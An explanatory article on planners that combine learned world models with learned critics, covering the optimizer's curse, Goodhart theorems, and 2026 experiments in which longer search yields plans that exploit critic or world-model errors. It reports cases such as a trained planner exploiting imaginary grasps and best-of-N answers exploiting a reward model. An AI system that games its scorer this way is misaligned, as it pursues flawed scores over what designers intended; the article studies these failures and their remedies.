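# Planning against a learned critic: is the written objective the one pursued?

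## What are a planner, a written cost and a learned critic?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a planner chooses actions by predicting where they lead. It tries out sequences of actions in a model of its surroundings, scores each sequence, and carries out the first part of the one that scores best. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. They used to write both the model and the scoring rule by hand. In many newer systems, a neural network learns the model from data. Another network supplies part of the score, because simulating everything that follows from an action would take far too long.

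The *planner* searches over the agent's possible action sequences, and the *world model* is a learned predictor of the states that follow from them. The *written cost* is a scoring rule that the designers specify, and that they can inspect and debate. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates how much cost is still to come from a given state. The planner looks for a plan with a low sum of the written cost and the critic's estimate, so errors in that estimate affect which plan it chooses. Whether the agent still pursues the written cost depends on how these parts interact.

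Some researchers describe an agent as minimizing costs, and others describe it as maximizing value, the long-run total of its rewards. The two descriptions are equivalent because a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

### LeCun's planning cycle

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described an agent of this kind in a 2022 position paper on OpenReview, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, and LeCun says that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere. His agent can react, using a policy network that maps the present state straight to an action, or it can plan. A planning episode runs as follows.

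1. **Perceive.** An encoder turns the sensor readings into a representation of the current state, s[0].
2. **Propose.** A module called the actor suggests a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. **Simulate.** The world model predicts the next state from s[0] and a[0], then the one after from that prediction and a[1], and so on up to s[T].
4. **Score.** The cost module gives every predicted state a number and adds the numbers up.
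5. **Improve.** The actor changes the sequence so that the total falls. Steps 2 to 5 may have to run many times.
6. **Act.** The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The rest of the plan lapses, and the agent plans again from a fresh observation.
7. **Store.** A memory keeps the states together with their costs, as training material for the critic.

The number in step 4 has two parts:

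C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, LeCun's name for the written cost. TC, the trainable cost, is the critic. Both are weighted sums of smaller terms. For a robot the intrinsic terms might register excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat or a low battery, and a legged robot might have a term that is low when it stands up. A further module, the configurator, sets the weights for the task at hand. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, while the critic goes on learning. The score of a whole plan is the sum over the predicted states:

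F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

To train the critic, the agent goes back to its memory, which holds times, states and intrinsic costs. It retrieves a past state s[τ] along with the intrinsic cost at some later moment, τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference

‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

The critic learns to predict the later written cost from the current state. LeCun calls this the simplest scenario and mentions richer targets, such as the expected discounted sum of future costs. The formulas are a sketch. Taken literally, F can count the same cost twice, once when the critic predicts it at s[1] and again when it occurs as intrinsic cost at s[4]. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an official summary from a few months earlier, listed "how precisely to train the critic" among the details still to be defined.

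The loss compares the critic with the written cost only at states in the memory, which are states the agent has been in or states its world model predicted during planning. The critic still outputs a value for a state unlike any of these (an out-of-distribution state), but the loss doesn't directly constrain that value.

### Why add a critic at all?

Each additional step of simulation requires another pass through the world model for every candidate plan. The predictions also get worse as the horizon grows, because the world model builds each predicted state on the previous one and errors accumulate. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to carry out only the first few planned actions and then plan again. But a planner that ignores everything after the first few simulated steps is short-sighted, and will not move away from a goal to reach the door that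 leads to it.

A critic covers what the simulation leaves out. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) gives the example of a simulated humanoid. Short-range planning handles its exact joint movements, and the learned value handles choices such as which direction to run.

Designers can instead give the planner a picture of the goal and have it minimize the distance between the predicted final state and that picture, measured inside the network's representation. LeWorldModel plans this way and has no critic. The rule is simple enough to write down, but it assumes that states close together in the representation are also close in time. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction does not guarantee this. Stretching one axis of a perfect world model's representation and adjusting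 the predictor to match leaves the predictions perfect, but it can make the nearer of two goals the farther one.

They also tested this in a world of two rooms joined by a door. A standard planner that minimized distance reached goals 100 steps away in 13.3% of trials. With a learned critic, which adds foresight, the same planner reached them in 73.0%. But a critic also adds errors of its own. On a task with a two-jointed arm, where plain distance already worked well, using the critic instead lowered the same planner's success from 98.7% to 88.0%.

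### The score in TD-MPC2

The second common way to combine the parts uses the critic only once, at the end of the simulated stretch. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent that learned 104 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to manipulating objects, with one set of settings. It looks three steps ahead and scores a plan by

R(z₀,a₀) + γR(z₁,a₁) + γ²R(z₂,a₂) + γ³Q(z₃,a₃)

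Here z is the agent's internal representation of a state, a an action, R the predicted reward for one step, and Q the critic's estimate of all the reward from there on. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a horizon of H steps, the formula likewise adds H discounted rewards and a final critic value multiplied by γ to the power H.

The critic can account for most of this score. On one of the main groups of tasks, γ is 0.99. If a plan earns the same reward r at every step forever, its discounted total is 100r. The three simulated steps contribute about 3r, and the critic supplies the other 97%. The critic doesn't necessarily determine every choice, since two plans may differ more in their first steps than in what comes after, but a small percentage error in the critic can be larger than the total reward from the simulated steps.

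The written part of the objective controls planning less directly in TD-MPC2 than in LeCun's design. LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost itself to the predicted states. In TD-MPC2, the designers' reward function runs in the environment, and R is a network that has learned to predict its output. The critic's link to the reward function is even less direct, because its training target is the reward just received plus γ times a critic's estimate for the next state. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Hansen and colleagues train five critics. To reduce bias, they compute the target using the lower estimate from two critics picked at random, with weights that lag behind those in training. The critics therefore learn largely from the output of slightly older critics.

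The design is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses a planner whose final score is the average of two randomly chosen critics as its baseline.

### How the planner searches

A 15-step plan for a body with six motors has 90 numbers. No planner can try every combination, so most use one of two sampling methods.

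The cross-entropy method (CEM) finds a plan by repeated guessing. The planner keeps a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for every number in the plan. It draws a few hundred plans from these curves, runs each through the world model and ranks them by cost. It then recomputes the means and spreads from only the best few plans, called the elites, and draws the next batch. After some rounds the guesses concentrate in one region, and the planner returns the best plan it has found. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) ran one of their experiments with four rounds of 256 plans and 32 elites. CEM needs only the world model's outputs, which is why *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes it as treating the model as a black box.

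In CEM, the ranking determines both which plan is chosen and where the planner searches next. Cai and colleagues separated these two effects using two simulated bodies, Walker and Cheetah. They started each search as usual but chose the first set of elites by each plan's real cost in the simulator instead of its predicted cost. The same imperfect model ran the rest of the search. The resulting plan had a lower real cost in all 12 combinations of task and random seed. The experiment had no critic, only prediction errors in the model, but the same would hold for any error in the score. A plan with an undeservedly good score draws later guesses towards itself and away from better plans that the model would have scored correctly.

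Model predictive path integral control, MPPI for short, also draws random plans, but it blends them. In the version that *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) sets out, a plan U with cost J(U) gets the weight

w(U) = e^(−J(U)/λ)

and the new plan is the weighted average of all the samples. The temperature λ controls how strongly the best ones dominate. Take two plans that cost 1 and 2. At λ = 1 the cheaper one gets 73% of the weight, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9%. In its basic form MPPI carries the mean over to the next time step and resets the spread to a preset value.

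TD-MPC2 combines the two methods. Its planner samples 512 plans, keeps the best 64, weights those exponentially, and refits both the mean and the spread. It does this six times, or eight for bodies with many motors. Some of the candidate plans come from a policy network, which is trained to favor actions that the critic scores highly. The critic therefore influences which plans the search considers as well as how they score.

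A planner can instead follow the gradient. If the world model and cost are neural networks or other smooth functions, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost. It starts from some plan and repeatedly adjusts all the actions slightly to lower that cost. LeCun's paper favours this method but recommends others, such as tree search or dynamic programming, where the cost changes abruptly. Gradient planning needs far fewer simulated plans, but it has tended to do worse. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. In a maze task, they compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted for a plan with the distance that resulted in the simulator. Under gradient descent, the predicted distance fell while the simulator distance did not. Under CEM, almost no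 gap opened between the two. They hypothesise that gradient steps lead more easily into states far from the training data. After they trained the world model on deliberately perturbed inputs, gradient planning matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time.

Cai and colleagues distinguish *search error*, where the planner misses a plan that its own model would have scored higher, from *ranking error*, where the model gives the higher score to a plan that turns out worse in the world. More search can fix only search error, but getting closer to the model's optimum can improve a planner's results in reality as well. When Cai and colleagues added gradient steps to CEM in 52 trained TD-MPC2 agents, at an equal computing budget, average return rose by 67.8 points in the ten agents for which the model predicted a large improvement, and by 0.2 in the other 42.

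### The design in 2026

LeCun kept to his plan in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University on 1 April for his company AMI Labs. He described agents that search for actions to minimize a task cost, subject to "guardrail" costs on the predicted states along the way. He advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in favour of model-predictive control, and to fall back on reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, "to adjust the world model or the critic".

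Three months earlier, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), a group that includes LeCun, had used the critic as the planner's entire score in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. They started from a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's preferred kind of world model, which predicts a compact representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Their written cost is one point for every time step at which the agent is not at its goal. They trained the encoder so that the distance between the representations of the current state and the goal approximates the discounted number of points still to come. An MPPI planner then minimizes that distance.

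In a room divided by a wall with a door, Destrade and colleagues' best version succeeded in 71% of trials when the agent had learned from small steps and 96% when it had learned from larger ones, against 55% and 89% for the better of two standard JEPA models. In mazes with layouts absent from training, it succeeded in 63% of trials, against 54%. They think the remaining failures suggest that the learned values are inaccurate, probably most of all between states far apart, which the training data cover thinly. Errors there matter because a planner needs a critic for distant goals.

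Sommer and Schilling's RP1, from August 2026, also replaces the search procedure with a network. In each round, the network takes the current plan, the critic's cost estimate for the state where that plan ends, and the gradient of that estimate, and outputs a revised plan. With the world model and critic frozen, it is trained mainly to produce a final plan that ends in a state the critic gives the lowest possible cost. RP1 simulates 9 plans per decision, while their CEM planner simulates 9,000. On a task where a robot arm has to move a cube, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for CEM with the same critic.

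Sommer and Schilling inspected the failures and found that the world model was predicting that grasps which missed the cube would still attach it to the arm. The planner had learned to exploit this error. They retrained the world model on the failed attempts, then retrained the planner, and success rose to 95.0%. They say this reduces the exploitation but does not end it. In the older designs, the planner is pushed towards states that the critic scores well only while a search is running, whereas in RP1 that pressure has also shaped the planner's weights.

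### Intended goal, written cost, effective objective

In his lecture, LeCun asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table. Three things could each be called the goal of a household robot that plans how to clear the table.

The *intended goal* is what the family wants, which is clean dishes in the cupboard, leftovers in the fridge, and no glass taken from someone who is still drinking. The *written cost* is what the engineers put into code, such as one point per step for every item that the camera detects on the table. A robot that moves all the dishes to the sofa has a written cost of zero but doesn't achieve the intended goal. The engineers notice this and add a heavy penalty for dishes on seats or on the floor, but they may still have no penalty for taking a half-full glass that someone is using.

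The *effective objective* is the quantity the running planner uses to rank its plans, including any errors in that quantity. Suppose there are twelve items on the table, the robot can carry one per step to the dishwasher, and it simulates three steps before relying on the critic. We omit the discount to keep the arithmetic simple. In the critic's training data, tall stacks of plates at the edge of the table appeared mostly just before a person carried them off in one go. The critic has therefore learned to predict very little future cost when there is such a stack, even though this robot's arm is too weak to lift one.

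| Plan | Written cost, three simulated steps | Critic's estimate of the rest | Planner's score | Actual cost of the rest | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry items off one by one | 11 + 10 + 9 = 30 | 40 | 70 | 36 | 66 |
| Build one big stack at the edge | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 10 | 46 | 66 | 102 |

The planner picks the stack because it scores that plan at 46 and carrying the dishes off at 70. Added up over what really happens, the written cost function favours carrying the dishes off, at 66 against 102 for the stack. The search worked correctly, since it chose the plan with the lower score. An error in the world model could have the same effect if, as with RP1's imaginary grasps, the robot predicted that a plate had left the table when its gripper had closed on air. Rewriting the cost function would help with the sofa and the half-full glass, but it would do little about the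 stack, because the engineers wrote that cost correctly and the critic misestimated it.

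## Why does picking the best-scoring plan favour the critic's errors?

The robot stacks the plates because its critic is wrong about one kind of state. A planner can make this kind of mistake even with a critic that is right on average, because the planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best score. A plan can score best because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the winner is usually somewhat good and somewhat overrated.

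To keep the signs simple, scores in what follows are values, so higher is better.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked this out for human decision makers. Someone commissions a study of n options, gets an estimate of what each is worth, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Call the true values μ₁ to μₙ and the estimates V₁ to Vₙ. Every estimate is unbiased, which means that if the analysts repeated the study many times, the average of Vᵢ would be μᵢ. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

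V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because μ_b ≥ μ_c, and the second because V_c ≥ V_b. The last term averages zero, because the estimate for b is unbiased and the noise in the study doesn't affect which option is b. So V_c − μ_c averages zero or more, which means the chosen option is on average worth no more than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The noise does affect which option is c, so the estimate of the chosen option can be biased even though the estimate for each option is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the disappointment vanishes only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option. Alex Turner has since used the curse to argue against agents built to maximize a score.

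Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment from picking that option is also 0.85. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v)ⁿ, so the highest estimate tends to rise as n grows. It averages 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

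The overestimate keeps growing as the planner compares more plans, but more and more slowly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the curse to planners that use a world model, and puts the overestimate at about σ√(2 log N) for N equally good plans with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. This formula is a little high at these sizes, giving 3.7σ for 1,000 plans. The CEM planner in the paper's experiments evaluates 9,000 plans per decision.

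The disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because errors alone then determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler also spaced three options at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as Δ grows. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that the original figures were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation. The corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 at Δ = 1, where the paper had 0.22, and 0.21 at Δ = 2, where the paper had 0.05. Some sources, including Ben-Haim's notes, still use the old figures. Having a clear winner does not eliminate the disappointment. At Δ = 1 the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and still suffers almost two thirds of the disappointment that comes with identical options.

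Choosing the best-scoring plan introduces less bias when the critic's errors are correlated across plans. Suppose two options are equally good, and analysts are equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated, and the chooser will pick an overrated one. If the errors always match, the chosen option is equally likely to be overrated or underrated, so the bias disappears. Likewise, a critic that overrates every state in the kitchen by 10 points does no harm to a planner choosing among plans for the kitchen. The harm depends on how much the error differs between candidate plans.

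### Search still helps, by half as much as it seems to

Searching is only useful if some plans are worth more than others, so let the true values vary too, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. A plan's score is its value plus the critic's error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest score among 100 plans is then 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so they also contribute equally to the winning score, and the winning plan is worth about 1.8.

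That is half its score, but a plan picked at random would be worth 0. With 1,000 candidates the winner scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3, so under these assumptions a longer search still produces better plans. Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is in the forecast and that the decision itself need not be bad. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for planners. If the errors are independent of the true costs and have thin tails, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. When σ is small, the chosen plan is therefore nearly as good as the best candidate.

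The inflated forecast becomes a problem when a critic learns from it. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the training target for a state includes the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this pushes the new estimate too high even if every old estimate was unbiased. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, trained on different data, so that the error that gets an action picked doesn't also inflate its value. Hansen and colleagues use the lower of two estimates in TD-MPC2 for a similar reason.

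### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat every estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what the options were likely to be worth before anyone measured them. They call this "disciplined skepticism". When values and errors are both normal, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted value = m + k(S − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here S is the score, m is the prior mean, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so k is one half. The plan that won with a score of 3.5 is therefore worth 1.8 on average.

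Picking the highest adjusted value doesn't bring the curse back, because the adjusted value is already the average true value given all the scores, and the choice depends only on those scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by adjusted values is, on average, at least as good as choosing by raw ones.

The plan with the best raw score often also has the best adjusted value. If all plans share the same prior and error size, shrinkage pulls every score towards the mean by the same proportion, so the planner picks the same plan but with a lower estimated value. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plan A scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2. A's adjusted value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and B's is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8,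 so A now ranks above B.

A reader's comment under the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each lid has an estimate of the number inside. One lid reads 50 and is exact. The other nine may be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so picking the box with the highest estimate yields 45 coins instead of 50.

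However, the remedy assumes that the prior matches the true spread of values and that σ is right for each plan. If the designers believe that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, k is 0.8 and they expect 2.8 from a plan worth 1.8. They make the same mistake if they believe the errors are half their real size. With a very wide prior, k is close to 1 and the correction almost disappears.

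Statisticians have ways to rely less on a guessed prior. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Mudd et al. (2025) study online experiments that companies use both to select a change and to measure its effect. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor so that the choice of prior matters less. But an experimenter can work out from the sample size how noisy a result is, while a critic's output for an unfamiliar state comes with no estimate of its noise.

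### One faulty plan in 10,000

So far a longer search has always helped. Now suppose the plans and errors stay the same, except that one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault in the critic, which scores it 20 when it is worth −10. Ordinary plans never come near 20 in practice (the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 on average), so the planner picks a plan that triggers the fault whenever the batch contains one.

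With N candidates, the chance of at least one faulty plan is p = 1 − 0.9999ᴺ. Let w be the average worth of the winner when there is none, which is half its score, as before. The expected true value of the chosen plan is then

(1 − p) × w − p × 10

| Candidates | Chance of a faulty plan (p) | Worth of the winner without a fault (w) | Expected score of the chosen plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
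| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.77 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 2.72 | 14.6 | −5.3 |

With 1,000 candidates, the chosen plan's expected value to the designers is 0.905 × 2.29 − 0.095 × 10 = 1.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.368 × 2.72 − 0.632 × 10 = −5.3. The best search size is around 200 candidates, and beyond roughly 2,200 the designers would do better to pick a plan at random. The expected score keeps rising as the search grows, so the designers can't detect the problem from the planner's own numbers.

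The fault also barely changes ordinary statistics. It adds 0.003 to the critic's average error, raises the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1.04, and lowers the correlation between score and true value from 0.71 to 0.68. An engineer who tested the critic on 1,000 random plans would miss the fault nine times out of ten.

Shrinking the scores by half reduces the 20 to 10, which is still the highest. Someone who knew about the critic's fault could use Bayes' rule to correct the score properly. A score of 20 is 14 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary plans, so it almost certainly comes from the fault, and the correct adjusted value is about −10. But designers who knew that much about the fault would probably have repaired it.

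The same arithmetic applies when a language model retries a mathematics problem until an answer passes an automatic check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that a passing answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of correct answers, ε the share of wrong answers that pass, and ρ the share of all answers that pass. If 1% of wrong answers pass and only one answer in 50 passes overall, about half of the passing answers are wrong. Human experts who re-marked such answers found more false passes among problems that had needed more attempts.

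Random sampling is also a fairly weak form of search. The planner in the example hits the fault only by chance, whereas CEM draws each new batch of plans around the previous winners. Gradient planning goes further by following the slope of the critic's score, which is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that even small errors can vary sharply as the actions change. An error of 0.01 × sin(1000x), for instance, never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A critic with an error like that would rank most pairs of plans correctly and still send a gradient planner in the wrong direction. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), success on one navigation task fell from 56% after 11 rounds of search to 28% after 60.

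### Thin tails and heavy tails

The fault is harmful because it is extreme. Statisticians use the tail of a distribution to describe how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, which has a thin, or light, tail, and slowly in a power-law distribution, which has a heavy tail.

A plan's score is its true value plus the critic's error. If both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a plan that scores 10 through a value of 5 and an error of 5 has a relative likelihood of e⁻²⁵, while one with a value of 0 and an error of 10 has only e⁻⁵⁰. Top-scoring plans are therefore very good but quite overrated. If value is still normal but the likelihood of an error x instead falls off as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 has a relative likelihood of one in 10,000. A value of 5 has one of about four in a million, even before counting the error of 5 the plan would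 also need. Almost every plan that scores 10 is then an ordinary plan with a very large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved theorems about this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus an independent error and study what happens among the top-scoring fraction.

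With normal goals and errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets harder. If the error's spread is a tenth of the goal's, trouble starts only when one selects about one candidate in 10²¹. With power-law errors and a goal that has a fixed range, harder selection first raises the goal's expected value, then lowers it to what it would be with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors is never to select a smaller fraction than the ratio of the error's spread to the goal's. If that ratio is a tenth, one can select the top 10% but no fewer. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal across all candidates. Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if the goal's tail is heavier, because the highest scores then come from exceptionally good candidates.

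*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results about candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming the error is independent of the true value. As the threshold rises without limit, the expected true value of these candidates approaches the average over all candidates if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. It grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper bound.

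Assuming that a critic's errors are independent of true value is a strong assumption, because the critic may well be least accurate in bad states. In an example from Kwa and colleagues that drops this assumption, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. Plans with a value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every true value, yet the highest scores all go to middling plans, since an error of 10 is far more likely than a value of 10. Kwa and colleagues say the true value of these top-scoring plans approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because the better middling plans need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but in either case true value no longer grows without limit.

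Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where goal and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. For candidates with a score above a high threshold t, the expected goal is about

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 the fraction is one half, as in the example of the 100 plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, where the critic makes big errors and overrates bad plans most, the fraction is −1/4, so the higher the score, the worse the plan, and not a single heavy tail is involved.

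The result is worse still when the critic's error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest, and the expected goal falls without limit.

All these theorems describe the limit of infinitely strict selection, which no planner reaches. In that limit, the one-in-10,000 fault is harmless, because no faulty plan scores above 20 and any higher score must come from a truly excellent plan. But finding such a plan would take about 10⁴⁵ candidates, so results for limited searches are more useful here. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that generate N answers and keep the one an imperfect reward model scores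 highest. The paper proves that a well-chosen N can be optimal under strict conditions, and that a large N leads to answers that exploit the reward model.

To test whether real scorers have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two language reward models. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet other researchers had seen true quality fall when they optimized hard against such models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value. Samples of this size are also too small to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million texts.

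Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ask what a robot's planner can guarantee if its designers know only the standard deviation σ of the scorer's errors over the N candidate plans. If the planner takes the best-scoring plan, it can lose up to σ√(N − 1) because of the scorer's error. As N grows, the top score typically rises far more slowly than this possible loss, so the guarantee gets worse without limit.

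In the worst case, nearly all the error falls on one plan. With 100 plans and σ = 1, the critic overrates one plan by 9.95 and underrates each of the others by 0.1. Its errors average zero and have the same standard deviation as those of the evenly noisy critic that led to a plan worth 1.8. But the planner will practically always choose the overrated plan, which is worth 0 on average if the error falls on a random plan, and about −2.5 if it falls on the worst plan. The planner's result therefore depends more on the shape of the critic's error, especially its rare extremes, than on its average.

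Bakshi and Bose also prove when a harder search helps. In MPPI, lowering the temperature raises the expected true value of a plan drawn according to the weights if and only if score and true value are positively correlated under the current weights. A test on other data may reveal little about that correlation. One of their scorers, trained to judge how well a robot arm opens a drawer, ranked 88% of unseen pairs of recordings correctly, but on the planner's own candidate plans its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the true values.

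## Do plans get worse when the planner searches longer?

In November 2026, Tian, Wen and Li tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by stopping a search after every round and carrying out the plan it had reached, using world models that other groups had released. The later plans were worse on several tasks, but a longer search did no harm on others. In other experiments from the same autumn, searching more led to large gains.

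### Executing the plan after every round

The clearest case is the Wall task, in which an agent must go through a door to reach a spot in another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained vision network would extract from future camera images. As with LeWorldModel, a plan's cost is the distance from its predicted end to a goal picture. In each of 30 rounds, the CEM planner samples 300 action sequences from bell curves and refits the curves to the 30 sequences with the lowest cost. The mean of the refitted curves is that round's plan. For each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round in the simulator, starting from the same state each time and without replanning.

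Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30. In a 60-round search, success ended at 28%. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which is the same distance computed from the image the simulator actually produced, rose after round 11. Success fell less with LeWorldModel, from 68% at the best round to 64% at the last on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door. On all three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

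Tian and colleagues report an *adversarial rate*, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails among those that the plan from at least one round solves. On Wall, some round solved 122 of the 148 problems and the final plan failed 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. In all 61 Wall problems where they could compare the working plan with the failing final plan, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. This is ranking error in the sense of Cai and colleagues, because the planner replaced a plan that worked with one that its model scored better.

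When the planner searched longer, seven of the thirteen tested combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The largest losses were DINO-WM's on Wall, 68% with the MPPI planner and 52% with CEM. JEPA-WM, a related world model, lost 32% and 14% on the same task. LeWorldModel lost 47% on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, 16% to 17% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. No model lost more than 8% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and DINO-WM lost nothing in a simple maze.

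The adversarial rate makes the harm look larger than the drop in success does. It counts a problem as solved if any of 30 plans solved it, so the rate would be above zero even if plans only fluctuated from round to round. On Cube the rate is 16%, but success ended only 4 points below its best round because the search began solving some problems as it stopped solving others. On Wall success dropped 17 points, which is much harder to explain by fluctuation.

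### Why the failing plans looked like good ones

Bad plans are hard to detect reliably before they are executed. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had already solved at some round. They measured how often each score identified the failing plan in a pair where the other plan worked, so chance is 50%. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, a standard test for out-of-distribution inputs, was right 47% and 46% of the time. The best of several other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%.

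These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans that score well on them. Every plan it keeps has a predicted ending that looks like the goal, whether or not the plan works. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images are. The world model predicted ordinary states, but the plans' actions don't lead to them.

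Limiting actions to the range seen in training prevents only some adversarial plans. On Wall, where some adversarial plans used actions larger than any in the training data, the limit lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range, and the rate stayed at 16%. There the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

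Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from the first to the second. If the planned action is very different from that estimate, the prediction is suspect.

1. The world model predicts the states z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on for a candidate plan. Each step from one state to the next covers a block of five actions.
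2. The extra network g reads each pair of neighbouring states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them.
3. The planner computes the average squared mismatch r between the estimated sums and the planned ones.
4. It ranks plans by predicted cost + λr instead of by predicted cost alone. The weight λ puts the two terms on a common scale.

The network estimates the sum of the actions because the individual actions can't be determined from the states. For example, a step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as the same two steps in reverse order. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

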